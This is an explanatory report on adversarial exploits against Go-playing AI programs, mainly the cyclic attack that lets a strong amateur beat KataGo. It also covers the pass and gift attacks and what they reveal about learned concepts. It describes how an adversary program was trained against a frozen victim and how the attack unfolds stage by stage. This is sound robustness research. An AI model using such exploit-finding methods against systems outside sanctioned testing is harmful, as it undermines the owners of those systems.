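# Human-executable and machine-precision exploits as evidence about what an AI system has learned

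## What an exploit is and what it means to have a concept

An exploit is a repeatable way of making a system fail. Some exploits of AI systems are easy to teach to another person, who can then carry them out without a computer. Others need inputs or timing that only a machine can produce, such as a faint layer of computed noise added to a photograph. This difference may be evidence about what an AI system has learned, though it isn't proof by itself. A fault that can be described in a few plain sentences suggests that the system lacks a concept, whereas a fault that depends on thousands of pixel values suggests a quirk of its arithmetic.

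The main case comes from the board game Go. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes how Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, beat KataGo, the leading open-source Go program, in 2022. He had no computer help during play, and he could repeat the win almost at will, taking 14 of 15 games against one KataGo bot.

Professionals cannot get such results by playing good Go. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player in the world, beat KataGo two games to one, but he began each game with a head start of two stones. This was worth about 17 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), and Shin aimed to protect that lead. He had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. Even so, he was the first professional to beat it in an official game with a two-stone head start,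 according to IT之家's *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026). The South Korean daily Chosun Ilbo, cited in 华侨网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), considered the result significant because KataGo had until then beaten professionals decisively at the same handicap.

Pelrine needed no head start. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes his plan, the cyclic attack. The attacker first places a small group of stones and lets the program surround it, so that the program's surrounding stones join up in a ring, called a cyclic group. The attacker then surrounds the ring and finally makes its capture certain before the program defends. Along the way, the attacker holds enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

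### The Go that the case needs

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones never move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a **group**, and each empty point next to a group is one of its **liberties**. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group **captures** it and removes it from the board. At the end, each player scores the points that their stones occupy or surround.

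An **eye** is an empty point enclosed by a single group. The opponent can normally play there only as the final, capturing move, because a stone placed there any earlier would have no liberties. A group with two eyes is permanently safe, or alive, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. A group is dead if it cannot escape capture even with the best play, though it may stay on the board for a long time before it is removed.

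In a capturing race, two groups, neither with two eyes, enclose each other so that each can survive only by capturing the other. In the position below, X is Black, O is White, a dot is an empty point, and the bottom row is the edge of the board. Assume that the stones in the top row continue upward and are safe.

```
3   O O O O X X X X X
2   . . . O X . . . X
1   X X X X O O O O X
    a b c d e f g h i
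```

Black's four stones on the bottom row have three liberties, at a2, b2 and c2. White's four also have three, at f2, g2 and h2. Neither group has room for an eye or can connect to other stones of its color. Because the liberties are equal, the player who moves first wins by one turn. If Black moves first, Black plays f2, White a2, Black g2, White b2, and Black captures at h2. If White moves first, White captures Black's stones in the same number of moves.

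Now suppose it is White's turn and White has mistakenly counted six liberties for the white group. White sees no hurry and plays elsewhere. Black then has the first move in the race, and White loses the four stones.

KataGo's blunders in cyclic games have this form. The essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* tells a human attacker to start taking the ring's liberties even when an accurate count makes the race look hopeless, because the program will keep playing elsewhere. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed move by move, the attacker started to encircle KataGo's stones at move 74 and took more than a hundred moves to do it. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring and its enormous lead with moves that someone with a few months' experience of Go might find.

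### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. Its creator, David Wu, described the design in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). The network takes in a board position and produces several outputs. The policy output, often called the policy network, gives each legal move a probability of being a good one. The value output, or value network, estimates the chance of winning. The ownership output predicts which player will hold each point on the board at the end of the game.

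Besides the positions of the stones, the input marks which stones belong to groups with one, two or three liberties, and it flags some simple forced captures. It does not mark groups with more than three liberties, so the network has to compute their liberty counts from the layout of the stones.

The search then reads ahead. It builds a tree of possible continuations and adds one position at a time, each of which the network evaluates. The number of positions examined before a move is the number of visits. At every branch the search follows the move *c* with the highest value of

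$$V(c) + 1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1+N(c)}$$

Here *V(c)* is the average evaluation of the positions seen so far after move *c*, *P(c)* is the probability from the policy output, and *N(c)* is the number of visits the move has received. The sum runs over all the moves available at that branch. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far. The second favours moves to which the policy output gives a high probability, and it shrinks as a move receives more visits. Roughly speaking, in a match KataGo plays the move that ends up with the most visits.

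This rule makes the search powerful, but it can also leave the network's mistakes uncorrected. Suppose only one quiet defensive move saves a large group, and the policy output gives it a probability of 0.1% and gives 99% to a move elsewhere. Suppose also that every position examined after the favoured move looks like a near-certain win (0.95, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win). An untried move starts with the average evaluation so far minus a penalty, here about 0.2. With the constants in Wu's paper and no added randomness, the search first tries the saving move after roughly 35,000 visits, when the move's second term has made up that 0.2. That one visit changes little if the value output also misjudges the positions that follow.

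In ordinary positions, far fewer visits are enough for superhuman play. Wang and colleagues put the threshold at about 128 visits a move for the strongest KataGo network of 2022, and rated the same network without search as a weak professional. These figures are approximate because they come from chaining together results between programs, with only a few matches against people to calibrate them, but the general picture is not in doubt.

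The network's judgement comes from self-play training. The program starts with random moves and plays against itself, using the network and search together. Because the search corrects some of the network's errors, the two together play better than the network alone. Training then adjusts the network's policy output towards the moves the search ranked highly, its value output towards the actual winner of each game, and its ownership output towards the final board. The improved network plays the next batch of games. Wu's main run took 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, produced 4.2 million games, and used no human games. Later versions trained for far longer. By September 2026 the volunteer project that now trains KataGo had switched to transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models.

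Wu added the ownership output to speed up learning. A win or loss alone gives the network little information about which part of the board it misjudged, whereas a point-by-point comparison shows where the error is. Wang and colleagues note that KataGo does not use the output to choose moves.

Self-play is limited because the program learns mostly from positions it tends to reach against itself. To counter this, Wu started some games with handicap stones and others from deliberately odd openings, and used smaller boards for many. Ring-shaped groups were still very rare, he says in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. Their rarity alone does not show what the network learned about them, because a player with a sound grasp of liberties can count those of a group in a shape never seen before.

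### Who found it, who understands it, who can carry it out

People often call an exploit "human" or "machine" without saying whether they mean who found it, who can understand it, or who can carry it out. The answers can differ for the same exploit, and the cyclic attack is the clearest example.

Wang and colleagues found the exploit by training an adversary, a program whose only purpose was to beat a fixed copy of KataGo (the victim). The adversary played about a million training games and used 14% of the computing power that had gone into training KataGo. It could query the victim's network on any position, which no human opponent can do during a game. It did not become good at Go. It played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server and settled at about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank, and one of the researchers, a novice, also beat it. The adversary therefore beats KataGo by exploiting a specific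 weakness, not through general strength.

People understand it nonetheless. Pelrine, one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games, saw the plan behind them and carried it out himself. Other players have since used it against several strong programs.

The same training run also produced attacks that no person learned to use. Early in training, the adversary was already beating an early, weaker KataGo network that played without search. The victim misjudged liberties in a variety of positions and lost stones, but an expert who reviewed a sample of those games found no consistent strategy that a person could state as a plan or repeat.

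In mirror Go, one player copies the other's moves, reflected across the board. People invented this strategy, and anyone can understand and play it. According to Wang and colleagues, it occasionally beats a program when no good move happens to break the symmetry, but not reliably.

When noise added to a photograph makes a classifier label a cat as a toaster, an engineer may know exactly how the computer calculated the noise but not why that particular pattern causes the error. Neither kind of knowledge would help anyone paint the noise by hand.

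The rest of this report classifies exploits by whether a person can carry them out. A **human-executable exploit** is a way of making a system fail that a person can learn and then carry out repeatedly without computer help. A **machine-precision exploit** needs calculation, timing or changes to the input beyond what a person can produce. Both definitions apply regardless of who or what discovered the exploit.

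A human-executable exploit is better evidence about what a system has learned when people can also understand why it works. Suppose a computer found one fixed list of 200 moves that always beat KataGo, because the program always gave the same replies. A person could memorise the list and win every time without knowing why. That exploit would be human-executable by the definition, but it would reveal very little about what KataGo had learned, since it might depend on a single unusual position. The cyclic attack, which Wang and colleagues call "a strategy that a human can learn and act on", requires the attacker to adapt to whatever the program does. The ring can form in different parts of the board and the moves differ from game to game, but the same description applies each time, in terms that Go players already use: inner group, ring, encirclement, capture. Because the failure fits that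 description across so many positions, one possible interpretation is that KataGo lacks the matching concept.

### Three tests of having a concept

"KataGo does not understand rings" could mean several things. As a working definition, a system has a concept if it can sort cases correctly by some property, including unusual cases, and use the result in deciding what to do. For the cyclic attack, the property would be something like "this group will be captured unless its owner defends now". We can then test whether the system sorts cases correctly, what happens inside it between sorting and deciding, and whether it uses the result in its decisions.

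**Sorting** tests a system by giving it cases that have the property and cases that lack it, and checking its answers. The unusual cases are the most informative, because a cruder rule can give the right answers everywhere else. Wu gives an example in the Go Magic interview. Some points look like eyes but are false, meaning that they will not keep a group alive. As a shortcut, players count an eye as false if the opponent controls two or more of the four points diagonal to it. This works for ordinary groups but fails for some that loop back on themselves. In a shape called the two-headed dragon, both eyes are false according to the shortcut, but the group lives anyway.

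The shortcut is a substitute rule, meaning a learned rule that agrees with the intended one in nearly all training cases but differs from it elsewhere. A single two-headed dragon might show whether a player has the concept of a real eye or only the shortcut, while a thousand ordinary positions would not, because the two rules agree on them.

Human players also fall for the two-headed dragon, but Wu observes that they usually understand it soon after someone explains it, while networks seem to need a great many examples. This difference is in how people and networks acquire the concept. A system that needed a hundred thousand examples would still count as having the concept if it then sorted every new case correctly. But it may have learned only a longer list of shortcuts. Testing it on cases unlike those examples would show whether it has.

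**Carrying the information.** A system may register a property internally even when its final answer is wrong. In a neural network, each layer passes numbers called activations to the next. If some pattern in the activations reliably differs between doomed groups and safe ones, the network carries information about which is which. This test is easier to pass than the others. The input already marks groups with one, two or three liberties, so the network carries that information whatever later layers do with it.

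One way to test whether a system uses a concept is to change the property the concept describes, hold everything else as steady as possible, and see whether the system's decision changes as it should. A Go player who has the concept of a group in danger defends when the danger is real and plays elsewhere when it is not.

A system can pass one test and fail another. Wang and colleagues remark that a person who hates mushrooms is unlikely to eat a poisonous one, however bad they are at telling the kinds apart. A test that measured only survival would give this person a perfect score, but if shown a death cap and a field mushroom, they could only guess which of the two was safe. A mushroom expert might identify every specimen correctly but, distracted by conversation, cook the whole basket without using that knowledge.

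Surviving an attack does not show that a Go program recognised it. As the adversary's training went on, it began to win less often against the early KataGo network. Wang and colleagues think this happened because the early network played many defensive moves once it was far ahead, whether or not they were needed, and some of them happened to save the group under attack. Human beginners do the same because they cannot tell when a defence is necessary.

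KataGo's design also makes it possible for the program to represent a ring's status correctly without using that information in play. The ownership output plays no part in choosing moves, so it could in principle mark a ring as lost while the value output, which does guide the search, still predicted a win.

Wang and colleagues found that KataGo's estimate of its own chances typically stays above 99% for most of a losing game and often collapses only one move before the capture. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, adds that the estimate can stay high for many moves after the group is beyond saving. If KataGo were judging its positions correctly and merely choosing bad moves, the estimate should fall as the ring came under threat. On these positions, then, the value output fails to sort doomed rings from safe ones, and the bad moves follow from that. Win rates, however lopsided,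 cannot rule out that some earlier layer separates the two and that the difference is lost on the way to the output.

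## The argument from a teachable exploit to a missing concept

Several people have concluded from the cyclic attack that KataGo lacks some basic concept of Go. They mostly leave the steps unstated. Filled in, the argument runs:

1. A person playing without a computer can hold only a short plan in mind.
2. A short plan that wins from many different positions must track a regular fault, meaning an error that the program makes whenever some describable condition holds.
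3. If people can state that condition in the terms of the game, such as group, liberty and capture, then the fault lies in how the program handles the things those terms stand for.

The conclusion is that the program lacks a particular concept, which for KataGo would be that of a group its owner must defend now or lose.

### Who draws the conclusion

The essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* comes closest to making this argument. Its author had improved at Go largely by learning to recognise liberties, live groups and dead groups. The essayist had assumed that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and its successors had learned the same concepts robustly. The attack suggested that KataGo had instead learned something similar that worked in training but failed under attack. The essayist left open whether KataGo almost had the concepts, with one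 or two bugs that further training could remove, or had a "huge field of miscalibrations", with another exploit to be found after every repair.

Gary Marcus, a scientist and AI sceptic, was less tentative in *David beats Go-liath*. He had long wondered whether AlphaGo understood Go or relied on massive data, and how it would cope with odd styles of play outside its training. He pointed out that "deep" in deep learning refers to the number of layers in a network and doesn't imply "conceptual depth".

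Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who worked on the attack with Wang's team, drew a similar lesson in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023). He called adversarial images "in some sense 'unnatural'", whereas the Go attacker uses an unusual but legal style that would give a human opponent no trouble. He told the senators that an average player could win this way, but this overstates the case, since Pelrine is a strong amateur. Russell concluded that superhuman performance "may sometimes be illusory", because a system may fail in situations unlike its training data. Earlier that year, he had told the Financial Times, in a remark Marcus quotes, that people were "far too hasty to ascribe superhuman levels of intelligence to machines".

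The claim that a system fails in unfamiliar situations is weaker than the claim that it lacks a concept. KataGo could lose its ring-shaped groups because nothing in it tracks whether a group is safe, or because something in it tracks this well for other groups but fails on rings. Marcus's phrase suggests the first explanation, but the games he cites fit both.

### How much a person can carry in their head

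The best defence of the claim that people need short plans came up in an argument about who deserved credit for the human wins. A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* found its headline misleading because people could execute the strategy, but a training run that used a lot of computing power had found it.

The essayist replied that this was ordinary computer preparation. Anyone about to play chess against Magnus Carlsen would study his games with a computer, and if it found a refutation of one of his favourite openings, they would play it. Nobody would then say that the computer had beaten Carlsen, or credit the win to a friend who had found the line or an opening book that Carlsen hadn't read.

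The commenter still thought it would be borderline whether the challenger had beaten Carlsen if the challenger could train against a perfect simulation of him, querying it millions of times. The essayist's reply is more relevant to concepts than to who deserves credit for the win. A person has to be able to memorise the computer's advice, and nobody can memorise a dense tree of winning lines. So the advice must be compressed, and the player must work out how to apply it to many different boards. When a human trainer gives such advice, we call it an insight, a tactic or a strategy.

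This is a good argument, but people can also memorise a long script of fixed moves. Shin Jin-seo used one in the second game of his 2026 match against KataGo. In an interview in Frank Lantz's *Go Lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse explains that Shin steered one corner into a huge, complicated opening pattern and played it perfectly because he had memorised the answers while studying with KataGo. Such a script fails once the opponent deviates from it, so winning from many different positions still takes a short plan.

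Could a short plan win repeatedly by luck? Suppose KataGo's serious errors followed no pattern, so that any given plan had a 1% chance of running into enough of them to win a game. (The figure is only an illustration.) The chance of winning at least 14 games out of 15, as Pelrine did, would be

$$15 \times 0.01^{14} \times 0.99 + 0.01^{15} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-27}$$

His plan came out of about a million training games, so it was not a random pick. But even if we count each game as a separate plan and suppose that Pelrine had the luckiest one, the chance is at most about 1.5 × 10⁻²¹.

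The calculation treats the games as independent, which they would not be if the attacker replayed the same moves. KataGo's play involves only a little randomness, according to Morse, so 15 wins with one script might amount to a single win counted 15 times. Replaying the key parts of a game that a bot has already lost is a known trick. A member of Wang's team mentions it in the discussion under the essay, along with the Flying Dagger, a specific and complex opening sequence that many programs misplayed until their developers added countermeasures. To the team's knowledge, the cyclic attack was the first exploit to consistently beat top programs using substantial search without repeating specific sequences. The inference from a short, widely successful plan to a regular fault is therefore well supported here.

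### When the terms of the plan mislead

The argument is weakest where it infers the location of the fault from the terms of the plan. An example the essayist used for another purpose shows why. In it, a computer's advice for beating Carlsen is to move a pawn one square and then bring the king out behind it (1. f3 and 2. Kf2), after which Carlsen would have a stroke and start playing at random. The essayist agreed that this would not count as beating Carlsen, because the trick is too simple, however hard it was to find.

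The imagined opening is also teachable, and a chess player can describe it entirely in chess terms. But those terms describe only what triggers the collapse. The underlying fault is medical, so we would learn nothing from the opening about Carlsen's grasp of pawns or kings.

KataGo has a real fault of roughly this kind, which Wang and colleagues found before the cyclic attack. Training their first adversary took the equivalent of about 20 days on one graphics processor, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of games against the strongest KataGo network playing without search, by exploiting the way a game of Go ends.

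The game ends when both players pass in turn. The adversary secures one corner and leaves stones scattered in the large area that KataGo controls. Human players would agree that the scattered stones are dead and remove them before counting. The Tromp-Taylor rules suit computers because they require no such agreement. Under these rules, the scattered stones stay on the board, and an empty area that borders stones of both colours scores for neither side. KataGo passes too early, the adversary also passes, and KataGo loses a game that human players would score as an easy win for it.

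A person could follow this plan, which is described in ordinary Go terms such as dead stones, territory and passing. In *The weakness of AI Go programs*, the programmer Bram Cohen says the programs pass as if Japanese scoring applied, in which the players agree on which stones are dead and remove them, even though the programs were trained under a different system. If he is right, KataGo identified the dead stones correctly and was wrong only about when it was safe to pass. This diagnosis is more plausible than the idea that KataGo cannot recognise a dead stone, which the plan's description might suggest.

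Wang and colleagues stopped the pass attack with a hard-coded rule that let KataGo pass only when all its remaining legal moves were inside territory it would keep even if it never answered another move. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. The rule weakened KataGo only slightly. In 1,000 games played without search, the new version won 456 against the old one. Cohen suggests a simpler fix, checking after any pass who would win if the opponent passed too.

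Both fixes leave the network unchanged and only stop a bad output from becoming a move, so the easy repair is not evidence that the network understood scoring all along. It does show that the engineers could separate this error from the rest of KataGo's play. When Wang and colleagues trained a new adversary against the repaired program, the adversary learned the cyclic attack.

Cohen describes another exploit, the gift attack, which may work because the program lacks information. Go's ko rule forbids recreating an earlier board position. The attacker arranges the board so that this rule blocks the move the program would otherwise play, and the program gives away stones for nothing. Cohen suspects that the network has poor access to earlier positions. If so, a human expert who saw only a photograph of the board might make the same mistake.

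He also explains the cyclic attack itself without assuming that the program lacks a concept. A human player can work out the local moves in a capturing race and then revise their judgement of the whole board. Current Go programs cannot use what the search works out in one corner to improve the network's later judgement of that corner.

The search also repeats work when the order of moves doesn't matter. If an attacker must fill ten outside liberties, a person counts to ten, whereas a search that treats every order as a separate line has 10! = 3,628,800 lines to examine. Cohen concludes that human-executable exploits reflect "systemic limitations of how those AIs operate", and that patching one exploit will not remove the cause.

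Cohen may well be right about the search, but his account doesn't explain why it matters that the group forms a ring. KataGo copes with many hard races without a ring, and according to Wu the misjudgement often goes away when someone edits the position to break the ring. The argument needs this kind of evidence, because the terms used to describe a plan show where the fault lies only if the failure appears and disappears with the thing they name.

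### Teachable and informative are different properties

Some machine-precision exploits also reveal a good deal about what a system has learned. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2026 essay, describes image classifiers that Fort and colleagues trained to give consistent answers when the same picture appeared at several resolutions. Attacks on these classifiers still had to be computed, but people could now make sense of the changes to the image. For example, to get a picture of an elephant classified as a dinosaur, the attack coloured the elephant green and added spikes. This suggests that the classifier recognises dinosaurs partly by the same features people use.

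Other computed attacks are harder to learn from. Wang and colleagues discuss one by Lan and colleagues (2022), in which a computer picks two moves to add to a Go board. KataGo then plays badly if it has fewer than 50 visits. No opponent could force those moves in a real game. The altered record also implies that KataGo has just chosen a poor move, so it may be failing because the input is strange.

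| | Informative about what the system learned | Uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| **A person can carry it out** | The cyclic attack: one plan, stated in Go terms, wins from many positions | A memorised winning sequence: it works only while the program repeats its replies |
| **Only a computer can produce it** | The elephant that turns into a dinosaur: the computed changes match features that people use | Two moves added to a Go board: the input is one that real play would not produce |

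The pass attack sits between the two upper cells. Although it is teachable and works reliably, it reveals very little about how KataGo judges groups. It mainly shows how KataGo handles the end of the game.

### No concept, or a rule that is nearly right

Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how far a teachable exploit should change someone's mind about why a program fails. Three possible explanations are that the program has no concept of a group in danger, that it has a substitute rule that is nearly right, and that the failure is noise with no pattern. All the numbers in this table are illustrative.

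| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of a teachable exploit | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concept | 10% | 0.60 | 0.060 | 28% |
| Substitute rule | 30% | 0.50 | 0.150 | 69% |
| Scattered noise | 60% | 0.01 | 0.006 | 3% |

The last column divides each product by the sum of the products, 0.216. Scattered noise goes from the most likely explanation to a remote one. The odds between the other two change little, from 1 to 3 before the exploit to 2 to 5 after it, because both make a teachable exploit likely. Anyone could beat a program that had no concept of a group in danger by attacking its groups, and if the program's rule failed only on rings, anyone who could build a ring around something could beat it.

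What separates these two explanations is KataGo's ordinary play. Suppose that a program with no concept of danger had a 1% chance of becoming superhuman in normal games, and one with a nearly right rule had a 90% chance. The odds then become

$$\frac{2}{5} \times \frac{0.01}{0.90} = \frac{1}{225}$$

in favour of the substitute rule. Someone could dispute every one of these numbers and still reach the same verdict, as long as they agreed that a player with no idea of danger would be very unlikely to beat professionals.

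Part of the disagreement is about the word "concept". Here, having a concept requires sorting unusual cases correctly, so a program with a nearly right substitute also lacks the concept. "KataGo lacks the concept" is then true, but it misleads anyone who takes it to mean that KataGo has nothing that serves the same purpose. The two explanations also predict different failures, since a program with a nearly right rule should fail mainly where that rule differs from the correct one, while a program with no rule should fail in all kinds of positions.

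In an interview with Lantz, Morse says that the ring exploit became famous because it was easy to understand, and that there is no particular reason why KataGo's other faults should be. Suppose a program had 100 unrelated faults, each with a 1% chance of being teachable. The chance of at least one teachable fault would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. People would find that one, teach it and write about it, while the other 99 stayed obscure. A teachable exploit is therefore strong evidence that the fault behind it is regular, but weak evidence about the program's faults in general.

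### Plus and quus

How could a program play millions of games correctly with the wrong rule? The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the classic illustration in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, they answer 125. A sceptic then asks how they know that this is what they have always meant by "plus". Perhaps they meant another function, "quus", which Kripke defines like this:

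$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x < 57 \text{ and } y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every sum the person has ever done fits both plus and quus, but if they meant quus, the right answer to the new question is 5. More practice wouldn't help, because any finite set of correct answers fits endlessly many rules besides the intended one. The sceptic can always move the threshold above the largest number tried so far.

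KataGo's training left it in a similar position. Wu estimates that a large ring whose safety is in doubt probably turns up in fewer than one game in a thousand, so a method of counting liberties that failed only on such rings would have worked in almost every self-play game.

The resemblance to Kripke's puzzle is limited. His puzzle is about what makes an answer correct. He considers whether a calculating machine could settle what "plus" means and rejects the idea, partly because machines break down and only the designer's intentions determine what counts as a breakdown. In Go, the rules already fix how many liberties a group has. The open question is what the network computes, and researchers can test that on as many new positions as they like.

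They can also learn more from failures than from successes. If the person answers 5, and gives the same answer after checking, they are not adding. A single wrong answer might be a slip, which is why psychologists distinguish what people know from how they perform on a given occasion, but a slip does not recur each time the question is repeated. But the answer 5 would not reveal which rule the person was following. It could be quus, or a rule that gives 5 only when the second number is 57. Similarly, KataGo's repeated losses with rings show that it does not use a correct method for judging them, but not which method it uses instead.

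### The dispute over natural abstractions

If learners can so easily pick up a neighbouring rule, it is puzzling that people end up with the same concepts. John Wentworth proposed an answer in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021). He defines an abstraction as a summary of the information about one part of the world that matters far away from it. Temperature, for example, summarises the motions of countless gas molecules in one number, which is enough for many predictions.

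The **natural abstraction hypothesis**, as Wentworth puts it in a set of slides, is that most human concepts are summaries of this kind and that a wide range of cognitive architectures converge on approximately the same ones. If it is true, many of an AI system's concepts should match human ones.

A reply in the discussion of *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* claims that natural abstractions are approximately discrete, meaning that none lies "arbitrarily close" to another. On this view, two people may define snow slightly differently, but their intuitive notions of snow won't be nearly but not exactly the same. This would explain how someone can learn what a word means from a few examples. KataGo gives some reason to doubt the claim.

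Liberties should be an easy case for the hypothesis, since the concept is clear and Go has very simple rules. One commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argued that KataGo had instead converged on a concept extremely close to liberties but different from them, which the hypothesis rules out. The commenter called this "a pretty big strike", and the essayist also counted the result against the hypothesis.

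Others in the discussion drew the opposite lesson. One saw the exploit itself as a natural abstraction over KataGo's mistakes. Although the adversary had learned from scratch, people could describe its attack in terms of live groups and capturing races. The attack could easily have been a series of reasonable-looking moves with no identifiable strategy. Another commenter thought KataGo had "almost learned" the natural abstraction and only lacked robustness.

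People can describe the attack, which shows that human concepts fit the adversary's behaviour, but the adversary's network could still be computing something quite different. KataGo's failure is stronger evidence, though it doesn't refute a hypothesis about a wide range of architectures. Wu tried similar positions on three other programs, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all of them badly misjudged the rings. All three share KataGo's general design and training method, so the four programs are closer to one case than to four independent ones.

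These programs did converge, but on a mistake. That fits a more modest view, which *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* explains by analogy with evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because they faced similar pressures in the water, and learning systems may likewise arrive at similar abstractions when their data and goals are similar. The agreement can break down when the architecture or training changes, or when someone searches hard for cases where the abstractions differ. This view also rules out much less. One commenter objected that if learners must share more than the universal pressures to predict well and save resources, the idea loses the strength that made it interesting.

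Evidence from outside Go does not yet settle the matter. Researchers at MIT had suggested that AI models' internal representations grow more alike as the models become more capable. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* reports that an EPFL team re-examined this idea in 2026, asked what the similarity scores meant, and found a more complex picture.

### People have teachable blind spots too

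Conjurors exploit human observers with methods they can teach one another. In one trick, the conjuror throws a ball into the air and catches it a few times, then repeats the throwing motion with the ball hidden in the hand. Many spectators see the ball leave the hand and vanish.

The trick depends on spectators having the concept of an object that goes on existing when out of sight, since a vanished ball wouldn't surprise someone who didn't expect objects to persist. But the trick also meets every condition in the argument, because the plan is short, it works on many audiences, and anyone can state it in everyday terms like "ball", "hand" and "throw". The argument would therefore wrongly imply that the spectators lack the concept.

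The best reply is that inattention or missing information can explain the mistake a conjuror's audience makes, but not KataGo's. The conjuror controls what the spectators can see, and they would get it right if they watched from behind or in slow motion. KataGo receives the whole board on every turn, and even ten million visits per move don't reliably prevent its mistake.

It is unfair to compare KataGo, which fell for the same plan in 14 games out of 15, with people, who catch on after a few repetitions. KataGo's network stays fixed between games and the program keeps no memory of them, so its last loss is no stronger evidence about its concepts than its first.

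Some human errors persist even when people have full information. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads on one point outwards and those on the other point inwards. The lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, but that person can say they are equal because the ruler gives them another way to check. KataGo's search is a much poorer check because it relies on the same network to judge the positions it reaches. Part of the difference between KataGo and a person may be that KataGo has no independent way to correct a bad judgement, which is close to Cohen's diagnosis.

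The essayist doubted that Carlsen has any weakness that a generally weak player could exploit as easily as the adversary exploits KataGo. That seems likely, but no person has been tested as hard as KataGo, because no one has been able to play a million training games against a fixed copy of a human player.

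## Trials in which people played the exploits by hand

Pelrine learned the cyclic attack by studying records of the adversary's games. He used no other computer help, according to *Human games*, the web page where Wang's team published his results.

The plan he took from the records aims at the layout sketched below, where X marks the attacker's stones and O the program's.

```
. X X X X X X X .
X . O O O O O . X
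X O O . . . O O X
X O . X X X . O X
X O . X X X . O X
X O O . . . O O X
X . O O O O O . X
. X X X X X X X .
```

The X stones in the middle are the inner group, which serves as bait. The O stones form the ring, and the outer X stones close it in. In a real game the ring is irregular, and the attacker's outer stones often have gaps through which the program could escape.

### One game, stage by stage

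One of Pelrine's opponents was a version of KataGo that Wu had trained for a tournament. It ran at 100,000 visits a move, nearly 800 times the search at which Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo becomes superhuman. Their paper shows four positions from the game.

Pelrine played White. By move 36 he had placed the inner group in the upper right of the board, where KataGo could surround it. By move 95 KataGo's stones surrounded most of the group, and Pelrine had arranged the position so that closing the ring was KataGo's best move, and therefore not a mistake in itself. A perfect player might also have closed the ring and then defended it.

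By move 122, Pelrine's stones surrounded the ring, and he only had to capture it before KataGo defended it. By move 210, none of KataGo's stones in that part of the board could escape, and the program resigned.

He took more of a risk against Leela Zero, another open-source program, also running at 100,000 visits. At move 95 he could have safely connected his stones, but he tried to complete the encirclement instead, and it worked. Leela Zero could still have saved its ring at move 156 by capturing one of the groups around it, but it didn't, and it resigned at move 199.

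The table gives the move by which each stage was complete in four of Pelrine's games. JBXKata005 is the KataGo bot that he beat 14 times out of 15.

| Opponent | Bait in place | Ring surrounded | Program resigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 100,000 visits | 36 | 122 | 210 |
| Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | 61 | 156 | 199 |
| JBXKata005, even game | 41 | 133 | 237 |
| JBXKata005, with nine extra stones | 38 | 141 | 227 |

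The numbers are approximate, because Wang and colleagues chose these positions to illustrate the stages. They are still some evidence against the possibility that Pelrine was replaying one winning game against a program that always responds the same way. The stages come in the same order each time but at different moves, and the ring in the even game against JBXKata005 formed in the lower half of the board. Pelrine could not have replayed a sequence memorised from an even game in the last game in the table, because that game began with nine of the program's stones already on the board.

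### How often it worked

Pelrine played the bot JBXKata005 on KGS, a public Go server, under the server's normal conditions for human players. Someone outside the research team ran the bot, which was the strongest available there at the time.

Fifteen games are few, so the 14 wins leave some doubt about his true chance of winning. A 95% interval by the Clopper–Pearson method, which Wang and colleagues use for the adversary's own results, runs from about 68% to 99.8%. The lower end is the chance of winning a single game, *p*, at which someone would win 14 or more games out of 15 only 2.5% of the time:

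$$15p^{14}(1-p) + p^{15} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.68$$

The upper end is the value at which they would lose at least one game only 2.5% of the time:

$$1 - p^{15} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.998$$

The method assumes that the games are independent and that the player's chance of winning stays the same throughout, which may not be quite true of someone who is still practising. But even 68% would be a remarkable score against a program that top professionals normally cannot beat.

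*Human games* explains that Pelrine captured the ring even in the one game he lost, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. The trap therefore worked 15 times out of 15, which gives an interval of 78% to 100%. This is the better figure for judging what KataGo had learned. Pelrine lost because he had given away too much of the board, so the loss is not evidence that the program had recognized the threat to its stones.

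His other series, against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, was less one-sided, and he won six of nine games, for which the interval is 30% to 93%. Leela Zero may be harder to trap, but the samples are too small to tell. If the four losses in the two series were spread at random over the 24 games, at least three would fall in the Leela Zero series about 13% of the time. The team published one win against each program at 100,000 visits, but no win rate.

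Pelrine also gave JBXKata005 head starts of three, five and nine stones, and won every time. Wang and colleagues judge that a professional given nine stones would almost never lose to any opponent, human or machine.

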